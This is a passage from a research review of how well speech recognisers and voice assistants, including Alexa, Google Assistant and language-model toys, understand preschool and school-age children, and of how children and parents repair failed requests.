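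The age gap appears in Bambara, a language of Mali, as well as in English. *Building an ASR Solution for Training and Assessing Children's Reading* (2026) describes a recogniser for children learning to read in Bambara. Further training cut the WER for readers under ten from 56% to 29%, still well above the rate for older readers, though the younger group contributed only 93 utterances.

Audio-language models have not solved the problem. These models combine speech processing with a large language model and can answer questions about a recording as well as transcribe it. *TICL* (2025) reports WERs between 12.8% and 20.1% for one of them, Phi-4-MM, on four collections of children's speech, when the model had no examples to imitate. In *ChildVox*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained two others further and tested them on primary-school pupils talking to a virtual science tutor. Qwen2-Audio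 had a WER of 13.3%, about the same as the 12.8% of the largest Whisper model after similar training. Audio Flamingo 3 had a WER of 27.4%, partly because it sometimes summarised instead of transcribing. For example, it reduced one pupil's long explanation of why an electromagnet needs electricity to "The electromagnet is not working."

These results provide little evidence about preschoolers, since the pupils were of school age. The 2026 comparisons also leave out commercial transcription services. The 2024 retest is still the best guide to how those services perform with children of about five.

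### Why the published figures disagree

For children aged about four to six, the largest Whisper model had a word error rate (WER) of 21% in the retest, and a small Whisper model had 85% on Singh's kindergarten recordings. DrivenData reports a range of 40 to 76% for children under six. The Learning Agency's *Closing the Child Speech Recognition Gap*, a summary of earlier research, gives "up to 35 percent" for ages 4 to 6. These figures can all be correct because a WER applies to one recogniser on one set of recordings under one set of scoring rules.

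The choice of recordings alone can change the word error rate (WER) more than tenfold. *Transcribing Children's Speech* (Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recognisers on two Dutch collections. The best WER was 5.46% on one and 70.37% on the other. A single medium-sized Whisper model had the best score on the harder collection and scored 5.54% on the easier one, so the gap is not explained by a difference between models. Someone who read only the low figure could conclude that children's speech is now as easy to transcribe as adults' speech.

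The ages overlap, so age cannot explain much of the difference. JASMIN, the easy collection, has recordings of children aged 7 to 11 speaking in quiet surroundings, mostly in full sentences. DART, the hard one, has recordings of third-graders who were still learning to read. Nearly nine in ten of these recordings are single words, and many contain broken or spelled-out words. They were also made in noisier places, with microphones of varying quality.

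JASMIN also had an advantage unrelated to the children's speech. Lathouwers and colleagues had trained the Whisper model on other recordings from the same collection, and some of the same children may have appeared in both training and test. Without that training, the large Whisper model had a WER of 16.9% on JASMIN and 77.6% on DART. The DART rate was still more than four times as high, but the familiar test material had clearly widened the gap.

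Competition entrants met a milder version of this problem. ZFTurbo, in *Qwen3 ASR Children Words*, reports a WER of 10% on the developer's own validation recordings and 20% on the competition's hidden test. A score on a developer's own recordings is therefore a weak predictor of how well a recogniser will work in a new home or school. Qwen (2026), which built the model ZFTurbo adapted, ran internal tests as well as public benchmarks because recognisers with similar benchmark scores can still differ noticeably.

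#### Distance and noise

Kennedy's team measured the effect of distance with a small humanoid NAO robot. They used a loudspeaker to play recordings of children saying numbers, at a constant volume, from different places around the robot. Its recogniser only had to choose from a short list of numbers. With the loudspeaker 25 cm in front of the robot, it got about three quarters of the recordings right. At one metre, it got 4% of the clean recordings right and 18% of those with background noise.

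Noise made no difference when the team fed the studio recordings directly into the recogniser, which got 81% right either way. At half a metre from the robot, accuracy was 65% for clean recordings and 44% for noisy ones. At one metre the noisy recordings did better, but probably by chance, since there were few recordings and the margins of error were wide. These percentages don't carry over to a smart speaker, whose microphones are designed to work across a room. But they do show why results from a studio microphone are a poor guide to how well a device will recognise a child calling out from the sofa.

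Classroom noise is still hard for recent models. *Meet the winners of the On Top of Pasketti* (Flasterstein, Daley and Moshontz) reports the results of DrivenData's competition. The winning system, by Kotaro Watanabe, had a word error rate of 18.9% on the test used for the public rankings and 48.4% on noisy classroom recordings. A version of Parakeet without special training scored 32.0% and 56.8%. Watanabe's system therefore made about 40% fewer errors than Parakeet on the rankings test, but only about 15% fewer on the classroom recordings.

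*Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (Li, Lavechin and colleagues, 2025) reviews work on long recordings of children under three. At home, noise from televisions, appliances and the street makes speech harder for software to process, as do people talking over one another. In one collection of family recordings, 7.5% of the speech overlapped. Privacy rules also prevent most research groups from sharing such recordings, so each group tests its software on different families and there is no standard benchmark for comparing systems.

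#### Reading, repeating and talking freely

Researchers generally find read speech easier to recognise than spontaneous speech, because fluent readers produce complete sentences with few restarts. Test recordings of children who cannot read have to come from repeating an adult's words, naming things or talking freely. When children begin to read aloud, their halting attempts can be very hard to transcribe, as they were for the Dutch third-graders.

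Google's recogniser was more accurate when the 11 children in Kennedy's study repeated sentences than when they spoke freely. Allowing for small errors, it recognised 38% of the repeated sentences and 18% of the retold ones. By 2024 the size of this gap depended on the recogniser. Janssens and colleagues measured how many letters would have to change to correct each transcript, relative to the length of the sentence. Google's error rate was 26% on repeated sentences and 41% on free speech, while Whisper's was 13% and 14%. With Whisper the gap had almost disappeared, at least for recordings that someone had already divided into sentences.

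#### Very short and very long recordings

Ashvin and colleagues found that Whisper's word error rate was highest for one-word utterances and fell as utterances grew longer. One- and two-word utterances were especially common in their recordings, which raised the average error rate. The researchers suggest that Whisper does badly on these because it was trained on 30-second stretches of audio. Another cause may be that some recordings are too short for the systems to detect any speech. In the retest, Azure and Whisper got only about half of the children's single numbers right, often for this reason.

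Very long recordings also led to more errors. When Janssens and colleagues submitted whole retellings of the picture book, nearly two minutes long on average, a pause between sentences sometimes ended the transcription early. Azure's letter-level error rate rose from 25% on separate sentences to 89% on whole retellings.

One-word recordings can also distort the average. In one recording from the competition, a child said "firetruck" and the transcript read "why do not you wear". That is one substitution and four insertions for a single spoken word, a WER of 500%. The scoring software had probably expanded "don't" into "do not", which would have added one of the errors. Flasterstein and colleagues compare this recording with a 15-word sentence about an elephant and a cow that was transcribed perfectly. The WER for the two recordings combined is 5 errors in 16 words, or 31%, but the average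 of their separate WERs is 250%. Studies that average in different ways can therefore report very different results for the same transcripts.

Scoring rules also differ on what counts as correct. In the competition, the correct transcript was the words the child meant, so "uh… eye doh-noh" should have been transcribed as "I don't know". A recogniser that tidies up children's speech can score well under that rule but badly against a therapist's sound-by-sound transcript.

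### How often would a five-word request come out right?

A WER of 11% may sound tolerable until it applies to every word of a request. Suppose a child says "play the yellow duck song", and each word has the same chance of being wrong, regardless of what happens to the other words. The chance of a perfect transcript is then:

(1 − WER)⁵

| WER | Where the rate comes from | Chance that all five words are right |
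|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | Adults, leading recognisers | 71% |
| 11% | Ages 5–7, pasketti-word | 56% |
| 31% | Ages 3–4, pasketti-word | 16% |

By this estimate, a three- or four-year-old would get a perfect transcript about once in six tries. The real rate is probably higher, because errors tend to fall in the same sentences, which leaves more sentences with none. A cough or a passing lorry can obscure several words in a row, and one wrong word can lead the recogniser to get the words around it wrong too.

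The retest allows a rough check of the formula. Sentences in those recordings averaged about seven or eight words, and with Whisper's WER of 21.3%, the formula predicts that 15% to 19% of sentences that long would be transcribed perfectly. The actual figure was 36.8%, roughly double. A request can also succeed without a perfect transcript, and 60.3% of Whisper's transcripts were right apart from small slips.

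Differences between children have a similar effect. If one four-year-old has a WER of 5% and another has 57%, their average WER is 31%. By the formula, the first child would get a perfect five-word transcript 77% of the time and the second less than 2%. Those two rates average 39%, whereas applying the formula to the average WER gives 16%, and neither figure describes either child's experience.

The formula also treats WER as the share of spoken words that are wrong, but inserted words count as errors too. In the recordings of Dutch third-graders, where most utterances were one word long, a WER of 70% would suggest that about 30% of utterances were recognised correctly, but 37% were. When the WER exceeds 100%, the formula gives each word a negative chance of being right, which is impossible.

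By contrast, a test that consists mainly of long sentences will probably underestimate the WER for a five-word request, and underestimate it even more for a child who just says "stop".

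## How often do commercial assistants understand and answer children?

For *Siri, is this you?*, Lovato and Piper (2015) surveyed parents and analysed YouTube videos of children talking to Siri. Most often, the children were exploring, asking Siri about itself to find out what it was. Requests for information, such as "Do whales sleep?", were almost as common. Some children asked silly questions or wanted a joke, and a few gave commands, such as telling Siri to send a text message.

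The videos couldn't provide a success rate because parents decide what to post, and a funny misunderstanding is more entertaining than a correct answer. To find out how often children get an answer, researchers needed a record of ordinary use, including the successes. The study did turn up a problem that better speech recognition would not fix: Lovato recalls in her dissertation that some children got Siri to understand their question and were then stumped by a screen full of text.

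### Two weeks with a Google Home Mini

In 2019, Lovato, Piper and Ellen Wartella published a study of logs from 18 families who had a child aged five or six and had never owned a smart speaker. Each family kept a Google Home Mini for about two weeks, and its log stored the audio, the transcript and the assistant's reply. The children's scores on a short word-reading test ranged from the bottom of the scale to fourth-grade level, so only some were pre-readers.

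The 18 children asked 924 questions. Google Assistant transcribed 820 of them (89%) correctly. It fully answered 463 (50%) and partly answered 73 (8%). For 130 (14%), its reply did not address the question. It refused to answer 201 (22%), with phrases such as "Sorry, I don't know how to help with that." In a few other cases, it offered to answer a similar question instead.

Some of the same exchanges appear in Lovato's dissertation. The two works evidently include some of the same families, so they aren't independent evidence. The dissertation adds a breakdown by age.

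| Age | Questions asked | Transcribed correctly | Fully answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 535 | 82% | 42% | 27% |
| 6 | 523 | 95% | 54% | 21% |
| 7 | 683 | 90% | 51% | 19% |
| 8 | 841 | 93% | 51% | 22% |

Transcription was clearly worst at five, when nearly one question in five had at least one wrong word. But even correctly transcribed questions often did not get a full answer. Assuming the assistant never fully answered a question it had transcribed wrongly, it fully answered 227 of the 439 questions (52%) it transcribed correctly from five-year-olds, and 55% of those from eight-year-olds. At that rate, transcribing every five-year-old's question correctly would have raised the share of full answers from 42% to only 52%.

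Most of the refused questions were unusual in wording or content. A five-year-old girl began, "How does the how do people who know what the weather is like", and went on to ask how they know. A person would ignore the false start. A six-year-old boy asked, "When was the nearest snow storm?", which an adult then rephrased as "the most recent snowstorm". A five-year-old asked, "How far can English count?", perhaps meaning how high one can count in English.

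Other questions were clear but asked for something the assistant did not offer. It gave no advice to one child who asked about "a good time to play" or to another who asked what to bring to the beach. It also did not answer "Can ghosts fly?" or "Why do zombies eat people?" One boy asked "What the heck is that?" about something the smart speaker could not see.

Requests for an explanation seemed especially hard, although the researchers did not count them separately. A six-year-old girl asked whether squirrels like pumpkins, and the assistant read out a newspaper extract that ended with a statement that squirrels don't particularly like them. When she asked, "Why do squirrels eat pumpkins if they don't like them?", the assistant could not help. Her question followed sensibly from the assistant's answer, and developmental psychologists consider "why" questions of this kind important for learning.

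The 50% figure may also be too high, because the raters did not check whether an answer was true or whether a child could follow it. When a six-year-old asked who the second-fastest person in the world was, the assistant replied that Yohan Blake was training to compete against Usain Bolt, the world record holder. An adult can work out the answer from that, but when the researchers asked the boy what it meant, he said, "I have no idea."

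Jokes could also mislead children. When a five-year-old asked "Do unicorns exist?", the assistant played sound effects and said that unicorns are everywhere, "even in the tech industry". Her mother complained that the reply made unicorns seem real. The raters counted a joke as no answer if it left out the information the child wanted, but a five-year-old may well take the joke for an answer.

The families were well off, with an average income of about $120,000, and the parents averaged nearly six years of education after high school. The parents' education could have made refusals more common, because children of more highly educated parents in the dissertation's larger group had more of their questions refused. Lovato suggests that these children may have asked more detailed or complex questions.

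### Three tasks with Alexa

In *Examining voice assistants in the context of children's speech*, Kim, Druga and colleagues (2022) tested Amazon's Alexa with 28 children aged five to ten in an after-school programme. The three tasks gave the children different amounts of freedom.

In the requests task, each child made ten requests of an imagined assistant or "magic phone" in their own words. Five had a definite goal, such as waking up at ten in the morning or playing a favourite song. The other five were more open, such as asking any question about a favourite animal. In the scripted task, the children read or repeated 20 set phrases, including "Call nana" and "Turn on living room lights". No assistant was present for either task, so the children got no feedback. In the conversation task, they talked to a live Amazon Echo for about ten minutes on any subject they liked.

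The team played the recordings to a 2019 Echo Dot and looked up Alexa's transcripts. Transcription accuracy on the scripted phrases rose steeply with the speaker's age.

| Age | Scripted phrases transcribed exactly |
|---|---|
| 5 | 20% |
| 6 | 28% |
| 7 | 42% |
| 8 | 61% |
| 9 | 61% |
| 10 | 78% |

The paper also gives word error rates for this task, from 64% at age five to 33% at age ten. These cover only the phrases that Alexa got wrong, so they are much higher than ordinary word error rates and aren't comparable with them.

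When the children chose their own words, accuracy no longer varied significantly with age. It averaged 60% in the requests task and 84% in conversation.

Kim and colleagues then separated recognition from answering more cleanly than a home log can. A researcher read each child's request aloud to Alexa, repeating it until the transcript was perfect, so any remaining failure came from what the child had asked or how the child had phrased it. Alexa still gave a correct or valid reply to only 53% of the 262 requests. "Valid" included explanations of why Alexa could not help, such as being unable to find a shop the child had named, so some of these children still would not have got what they wanted. Alexa gave a fully correct response to 59% of the requests with a definite goal and 47% of the open ones. These also combine to about 53%, so the researchers may not have kept "correct" and "valid"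 apart in every count.

The live conversation produced a similar result. Alexa responded correctly to 261 of 516 utterances (51%). It mistranscribed 72 (14%), and it transcribed the other 183 (35%) correctly but did not give a correct response. Mistranscription therefore accounted for 28% of the failures. In one case where the transcription was correct, a child said "Count by fives" and Alexa played a music station based on a song with that title.

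Younger children did worse in the requests task even with perfect transcripts, partly because of how they phrased their requests. When asking for help with waking up, a third of the children used the pattern "set an alarm for 10 AM", while one of the younger ones asked, "What are some ways to help me get up?" Children aged five to seven used significantly more phrasings that nobody else in the study used, and Alexa was less likely to respond well to these. There are few ways to ask for a song, and nearly 90% of children succeeded with that request, including the youngest.

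The children also often tried to get to know Alexa or tell it about themselves, which it was not built to handle. These attempts made up 40% of their utterances in conversation and were much like the questions about Siri in the YouTube videos. Alexa had a few prepared answers, such as that its favourite car was Lightning McQueen, but it more often avoided the question.

### Was recognition already good enough?

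Kim and colleagues conclude that, at recognising speech, assistants were "sufficiently sophisticated to accommodate young children as first-class users". This seems reasonable, because their 84% recognition rate for free conversation is close to the 89% that Lovato and her co-authors found in homes with another company's product. In both studies, when school-age children asked whatever came to mind, the assistant failed more often at answering than at transcribing.

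The conclusion is much weaker for the youngest children. The study had 28 children across six ages, an average of fewer than five at each age. The reported standard deviation for five-year-olds on the scripted phrases is zero, so either there was only one or they all scored 4 out of 20. That group is too small to establish either that Alexa gets 20% of five-year-olds' phrases right or that five-year-olds do as well as ten-year-olds. Kim and colleagues claim the latter because the difference between ages in the conversation task was not statistically significant. But with so few children, and individual scores in that task ranging from 33% to 100%, the test would probably have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points between two ages.

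Freedom to choose words also makes recognition look better. A child who can talk about anything can avoid words she finds hard to say, and can drop a subject when Alexa doesn't understand her. The scripts prevented both. Kim and colleagues suggest that the scripts' vocabulary caused some of the age difference, and that feedback from the live device helped children to adapt. The requests task fits the suggestion about feedback, because the children used their own words without feedback and accuracy was only 60%. But those requests also included song titles and shop names, which may have been harder to recognise.

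Lovato's dissertation shows no sign of steady improvement in how accurately children's questions were transcribed. Across all ages, 91% of questions were transcribed correctly in the first week and 86% afterwards, a difference that was not significant. The comparison is uneven because three quarters of the questions came in the first week. If children do adapt, they may do so quickly.

A child can avoid difficult words if she is happy to talk about something else, but a child who wants the song about the yellow duck has to say "duck". Similarly, a request to turn on the living room lights has to specify the room and the action. For requests like these, the scripted results, poor as they are, may be the better guide.

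#### Requests that never reach the log

Lovato's 89% is a share of logged questions, so it leaves out every attempt that failed to wake the speaker. Some log entries had no audio, only a label such as "unrecognized voice command", so the raters could not identify them as children's questions.

Leaving failed wake attempts out of the log could greatly inflate the success rate. Suppose, for illustration, that a speaker fails to wake for 20 of a five-year-old's 100 attempts and correctly transcribes 82% of the remaining 80. The log would show a success rate of 82%, although the speaker understood only about 66 of the 100 attempts.

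The conversation task at the school was also easier than ordinary use because the children sat in a quiet room and the researchers told them to say "Alexa" and wait for the blue light before asking a question. At home, a four-year-old may start talking right away, without these instructions or a quiet room.

#### Children under five

Neither study included children under five, who make up about half of the pre-reading group. Oranç and Ruggeri (2021) included some in *Alexa, let me ask you something different*. They invited German-speaking children aged three to ten to talk to Alexa at the Berlin Zoo and analysed questions from 43 of them, the youngest aged three and a half.

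On average, 52% of Alexa's responses were relevant and correct. In another 22%, Alexa replied that it did not know, 17% were irrelevant, and 9% required the child to work out the answer. For example, when one child asked how old Alexa was, it gave the date it became available.

The 52% is close to the results for older children, and Oranç and Ruggeri found no significant link between age and the share of responses that were proper. But this figure leaves out questions that got no response, and younger children were less likely to get one. They also spent more of their turns checking whether Alexa could hear them. The analysis excluded four children, about one in twelve of those who tried to talk to Alexa, because nobody could understand their questions or they only asked whether it could hear them. The youngest children's chance of asking something and getting a proper answer was therefore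 probably well below 52%.

Children with more experience of assistants got a response more often, even after allowing for age. They may have learned how to talk to the device, or their parents may have bought one because the children could already use it.

### Assistants and toys built on language models

All of these assistants predate the switch to large language models, which generate a reply word by word instead of matching a request to a prepared function or reading out part of a web page. Amazon's Alexa+, Google's Gemini for Home and ChatGPT's voice mode all use large language models, so the earlier percentages are a poor guide to how these products perform with children.

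A language model could probably avoid many of the refusals that Lovato recorded. It can make sense of a restarted sentence or of "nearest" used to mean "most recent". If it has the earlier conversation as context, it can also explain why squirrels eat pumpkins they don't like. Kim's finding that unusual phrasing led to failure might no longer hold. But recognition errors can still mislead a language model. If "duck" is transcribed as "truck", the child may get a fluent and friendly answer about trucks.

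The most detailed recent evidence comes from toys. For *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) held two sessions in October 2025 with eight children aged 6 to 11 and three plush toys from the company Curio. The toys use language models to hold open-ended conversations. The team studied about four hours of video and the toys' conversation logs to understand how the children played, but did not calculate an accuracy rate.

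Conversations with the toys often broke down for several reasons, including misheard speech and rigid commands. When a boy talked about "killing Grok", a plush rocket, the toy misrecognized this as "killing rocks" and responded with unrelated information. The toys also needed the exact phrase "go to sleep" to switch off. The boy who tried "go to bed" complained that the toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times".

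The toys also failed to carry on with earlier activities, which a language model should be good at. When a girl asked for a story and later told the toy to "continue", it stayed silent or asked a stock question such as "What would you like to do today?" The toys often kept talking when children tried to interrupt. Two boys said Alexa "interrupts less" and "responds faster" than their toy.

These failures don't prove that language models made assistants worse for children. The sessions did not include an Alexa device, so the boys were comparing from memory. Two or three children often shared a toy, and their voices may have overlapped. Some of the trouble came from Curio's design, such as sending children to its phone app when they asked for music. A company could fix the "go to bed" problem without changing the language model.

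The toys did better than Alexa on personal questions, which they readily answered and Alexa had tended to avoid. When one toy said that its favourite number was seven, three children squealed with excitement. But success is harder to measure when a toy always replies. In Lovato's study, 22% of questions ended in a refusal, which at least let the child know that the request had failed. A language model could reply to most of those questions without answering them correctly. In UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026), Dangol warned that the toys will sometimes "give wrong answers".

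Some evidence on younger children comes from a year-long project on language-model toys and children up to the age of five, described in the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*. The researchers watched children play with Gabbo, one of the Curio toys that Dangol's group used. According to the summary in *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026), from the Cambridge research centre CHIA, such toys could support language development, but they can misunderstand children and do poorly in pretend play.

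According to UNB's *Researchers warn AI toys for toddlers may misread emotions, call for regulation*, a news agency report on the study, children aged three to five often struggled to hold a conversation with Gabbo. The toy did not recognise interruptions or distinguish children's voices from adults'. A toy that cannot tell these voices apart could mistake a parent's remark for the child's reply.

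When a three-year-old told the toy Gabbo "I'm sad", it replied "Don't worry!" and described itself as happy. The reply alone doesn't show whether the toy misheard "sad" or heard it correctly and responded badly. To find out, someone would have to compare the recording with the toy's transcript, as Lovato did with Google's logs.

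## What do children and parents do when the assistant fails?

People often misunderstand young children, so the children get plenty of practice at clearing up misunderstandings. Linguists call this repair, a term for anything a speaker or listener does to restore understanding. In *Why Doesn't It Work?* (2018), a study of preschoolers and a voice-controlled game, Cheng, Yen and colleagues cite earlier research in which toddlers' first attempts to tell their mothers something failed about two thirds of the time. In another study they cite, children tried again more than 99% of the time when a researcher seemed not to understand them.

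Parents make it easier for a child to clear up a misunderstanding. A mother who has caught only part of a sentence may ask, "You want what to eat?", which tells the child that she understood everything except the food. A voice assistant usually gives the child much less information about which part it missed.

### Two weeks with a broken duck game

Cheng and her co-authors were evaluating Cookie Monster's Challenge, a tablet game from Sesame Workshop and PBS Kids, in the homes of 14 children aged three to five, and had not planned to study breakdowns. In one voice-controlled mini-game, a cartoon duck walks on and off the screen, and the child has to say "quack" while it is visible. The game normally accepts almost any sound as a quack. If the child stays silent in the early levels, the duck holds a wing to its ear and Cookie Monster says, "Quick, say quack out loud!"

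The researchers had also installed an app that recorded five minutes of sound when the game started and again at random times. While recording, the app took over the microphone, so the game received no sound. This mistake produced 107 usable recordings of children talking to a game that could not respond. All the families had first played a working version in the laboratory, and the mini-game still worked at home whenever the app was not recording.

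| What the child did | Share of recordings |
|---|---|
| Repeated the word | 79% |
| Changed the volume | 63% |
| Changed the word or its pronunciation | 34% |
| Sounded frustrated | 23% |
| Stopped trying | 17% (18 recordings) |
| Asked a parent to take over | 6% (6 recordings) |

The percentages are shares of recordings, not of children, and they overlap because children often tried several things in one recording. All 14 children repeated themselves at some point, and five did so in every recording.

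Typically, a child said "quack", waited for up to ten seconds, and then said it again. Many got louder, and one explained to his mother, "You have to say it loudly." Others tried "Qu… Qu… Quack", a very long "quaaaack" or "Queek!" One child took the instruction to "say quack out loud" literally and shouted, "QUACK OUT LOUD!" Cookie Monster's spoken prompt played 91 times in the recordings and nearly always led to another attempt. Children ignored it only twice.

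Cheng and colleagues link this behaviour to earlier findings on how toddlers talk to adults. Toddlers tend to repeat themselves to a familiar adult, who probably wasn't listening, and to reword for a stranger, who may not know how they talk. The children in the duck game did both, as if they were testing whether the game had missed the word or needed a different one. This interpretation is plausible, but the recordings don't show what the children were thinking. The researchers also say the children may have answered the prompts out of habit.

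The children may be less patient with other failures. They had good reason to keep trying because the game had worked on other occasions, and they didn't have to try for long because it moved on by itself after 6 to 35 seconds. A child who badly wants a particular song may get frustrated sooner.

#### How the parents reacted

In 54% of the recordings, a parent was helping or present in the background. The team sorted parents' reactions into four stages: suggesting, intervening, resigning and pronouncing. Parents first gave advice, such as "Keep going, try again". Then they quacked at the tablet themselves. When that failed, they ran out of ideas ("What does that duck want?"). Some finally declared the game broken; one mother said, "The duck one's just not gonna work for a while."

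Parents did not always go through the stages in order. In a single round, one mother quacked, said she didn't know what was wrong, told her child to try once more, quacked again and then decided that sound didn't work on the tablet.

Parents also changed their view of who was at fault. At first they tended to attribute the failure to the child, and one asked, "Why can't you say it?" Later they reassured the child with remarks such as "You're doing the right thing" and "That's a good quack!" Only parents looked for a technical fault, for example by offering to check whether the microphone was on. The fault was technical and nothing was wrong with the children's speech, so most of the parents' earlier advice could not have helped.

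The paper doesn't give a number for each stage. Its introduction states that children gave up only after a parent had decided the game could not be fixed. A child stopped trying in 18 recordings, but the results don't connect this with anything a parent had said, so they don't establish the claim.

#### What complete silence cannot show

The game had no sound input, so it couldn't respond to anything the children said. The recordings therefore show what young children try when they have no clue about what went wrong, and how long they persist. They can't show which repairs work, or whether children fit the repair to the error, for instance by stressing "duck" after hearing the assistant say "truck".

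The game also gave children the exact word to say. They could not shorten the request, add a detail or rephrase it, so the 34% of recordings in which a child varied the word can't be compared with how often children reword a request to Alexa. Cheng and colleagues left two common failures for future work: mistaking one word for another, and getting the words right but not the intention.

The duck game most closely resembles a missed wake word, though a real speaker may wake on the third try.

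### Wrong answers as clues

A smart speaker's reply can help a family repair a failed exchange, though some replies help more than others. Erin Beneteau, a speech-language pathologist, led a 2019 study at the University of Washington in which ten families with children used an Amazon Echo Dot for four weeks. None had owned a smart speaker before, and all ten had communication breakdowns with it. Parents and children often worked together to repair these breakdowns, telling each other what to say or steering the exchange back to the original subject. Researchers call this help discourse scaffolding.

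Beneteau writes in the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Alexa, Let's Work on Your Communication Skills* that Alexa often answered a failed request with a neutral phrase such as "hmmm… I'm not sure", which did not show the family what had gone wrong. When Alexa acted on a misunderstanding instead, they at least got a clue.

In one exchange, a mother suggested that her child ask whether Alexa spoke Spanish. The child said, "Alexa, count in Spanish", and Alexa replied "contar", Spanish for "to count". The answer was wrong, but it showed that Alexa had recognised the words and taken "count" as a word to translate. The family could then try "count to ten in Spanish". If Alexa had said "I'm not sure", they could not have known whether it had misheard the child, had not understood the phrase or could not count in Spanish. Speaking more clearly might fix a mishearing, but not the other two problems.

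Research with adults has produced similar findings. Cho and Rader studied Google Home's replies in 2020 and found that it most often responded to a breakdown with a general statement that it could not help. They found that this response gave users the fewest clues and that unrelated answers could be more useful.

However, a clue only helps someone who can interpret it. *Alexa, You're Really Stupid* (Mavrina, Szczuka and colleagues, 2022) describes a boy and a girl in Germany who wanted to know which animal is the most agile ("gelenkigste"). Over eight requests, Alexa told them about the most venomous animal, the smartest, the longest and the smallest, listed television programmes about aliens, answered twice that it didn't know, and finally said that it liked seahorses, at which point the children gave up.

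The log shows that the children ran into two problems. In three requests, Alexa replaced "gelenkigste" with a similar-sounding word: "giftigste" (most venomous), "längste" (longest) or "beliebteste" (most beloved). In two others, it transcribed the word more or less correctly but still gave the wrong answer. The children made small changes to the rest of the sentence, spoke louder and took turns, but kept the difficult word in nearly every attempt. An adult might have guessed that the word was causing the trouble and tried a synonym.

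Adults don't always manage it either. A man in the same study asked Alexa to list the member countries of the WHO. When he then asked what the WHO was, Alexa described Browser Helper Objects, which are add-ons for an old web browser. He apparently realised that the abbreviation was the problem and tried the full name, but he called it the "World Human Organisation" and still had no list after nine requests.

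These examples support Beneteau's point that a visible error gives more information than a neutral reply. They don't establish that families repair more breakdowns after a visible error, which would require counting the outcomes after each type of reply. A four-year-old may struggle to recognise a wrong answer, let alone trace it to a particular word. The child who hears a song about a yellow truck has an easier time because she knows what she asked for and can hear that she didn't get it.

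### Repairs over five weeks

Mavrina and her co-authors lent Echo Dots to families in early 2020 and analysed five weeks of logs from nine of them. These households had 11 children aged 6 to 11, most of them past the pre-reading years. Like Lovato's logs, these let the team compare what people said with what the assistant had recognised.

The families usually gave up when a request failed. For every 100 requests, they repaired about 2 breakdowns and abandoned about 11, so only around 15% of the exchanges that began with a failed request ended with a successful one. These numbers combine children and adults, and they can't show whether someone who gave up on Alexa found the answer another way, such as on a phone.

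The children in the German study, who were older than those in the duck game and had much more freedom in how to word a request, rephrased their requests more often than they repeated them word for word. In the duck game, where rephrasing was hardly possible, repetition had been the most common response.

Between the first and second parts of the study, children's repetitions fell from 5.5 to 2.8 per 100 requests, and adults' from 3.5 to 1.8. Mavrina and colleagues suggest that people may have learned that repetition seldom works, although they had not yet checked how often it did. The evidence for the decline is thin, because its p-value was 0.047, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05, and it was the only significant change among the four kinds of behaviour they tested. If nothing had changed and the four tests were independent, there would still be about a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of at least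 one significant result.

The study found no significant effect of age on how people repaired breakdowns, but with nine families it could easily have missed a real difference. Children repeated themselves more than adults in both periods. The researchers say they could not tell from their tests whether age affected rephrasing, changes in pronunciation or volume, or giving up straight away.

Five weeks may also be too short for children to become independent. Mavrina and colleagues report that *He Is Just Like Me* (Garg and Sengupta, 2020), a long-term study of smart speakers in families, found that children needed less help after two to three months. The children may have learned how to phrase requests, or they may have stopped asking for things that didn't work. Mavrina and colleagues also cite a separate long-term study in which Amazon Echo owners lost interest and ended up using the device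 mainly for simple functions.

Children still rely on the same repairs with toys built on language models. In sessions Dangol and colleagues held with 6- to 11-year-olds, one girl asked a plush toy for a song, then held it close to her face and asked again. When it stayed silent, she banged on its head and told it to wake up. Two boys who could not interrupt their toy ordered it to stop, adding, "You're arrested." When that failed, they asked for a joke, one of the things the toy kept offering, and it told them one.

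### Does it help to repeat a request or say it differently?

Repeating a request helps if the failure was bad luck, such as a door slamming over the word "duck". If each attempt has the same chance p of success, regardless of earlier attempts, the chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

By the earlier rough estimate, an assistant correctly recognises every word of a three- or four-year-old's five-word request about 16% of the time. Three attempts would raise the chance of at least one perfect result to 41%. For a child with a word error rate of 57%, the chance is 1.5% on each attempt and only about 4% over three. Even 4% may be too high, because the estimate treats errors as random, and a child who always says "wice" for "rice" makes the same mistake each time.

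Many children also change how they speak. For *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech* (2024), Cohn, Barreda and colleagues recorded 49 children aged 7 to 12 and 68 adults on video calls. Each participant read sentences such as "The word is pig" to a researcher and to an Amazon Echo. The researcher or the device then reported hearing a word and asked for the sentence again. For 4 of the 24 sentences, the script included a staged error, such as "I heard pick or pig."

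Children and adults both spoke more slowly and at a higher pitch to the Echo than to the researcher. Adults mainly lengthened their sentences, while children raised their pitch more than adults did, and raised it further after the device seemed to mishear them. Cohn and colleagues suggest that children have learned from experience to expect misunderstandings.

The study can't show whether these changes help, because the Echo played a fixed script, with five-second pauses for the participant to speak, and did not recognise speech. Raising the pitch and slowing down might increase errors, since Ghai and Sinha reduced errors by lowering the pitch of children's recordings or speeding them up. Raising the pitch and slowing down take a child's voice further from the adult speech that Ghai and Sinha's recogniser was trained on.

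The harm is probably slight in calm speech. Children's average pitch rises by about a quarter of a semitone, or 4 Hz for a voice at 250 Hz, according to a rough calculation from Cohn's published model. Shouting changes a voice far more, but the study could not measure loudness because the video-call software evened it out. But a louder voice is easier to pick out over a television or a running tap, and careful speech may separate "duck" from "truck" more clearly. Whether these benefits outweigh the harm will depend on the recogniser, the room and the reason for the original error.

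Preschoolers may not change their voices in the same way. Cohn's team mentions a German experiment in which five- and six-year-olds raised their pitch and volume more for what seemed to be a person than for a voice assistant. In another study they cite, Swedish children aged 9 to 12 responded to a computer character's error by speaking louder and with more exaggeration, while adults tended to rephrase. Rephrasing has an advantage when Alexa doesn't know a phrase, since saying it louder won't help.

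### Parents' workarounds

Parents can repeat the request themselves, supply a phrase that works, coach the child, type the request or give up. These workarounds address different problems, and researchers have documented some much better than others.

| Workaround | Documented example | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the request in an adult voice | Parents quacked at the tablet in the study by Cheng and colleagues | No total; children asked for it in 6 of 107 recordings |
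| Supplying a phrase that works | A mother reworded her son's question in the study by Mavrina and colleagues | Occasional; no total |
| Coaching pronunciation | Some parents corrected how the child said "quack" | Uncommon in the duck game; no total |
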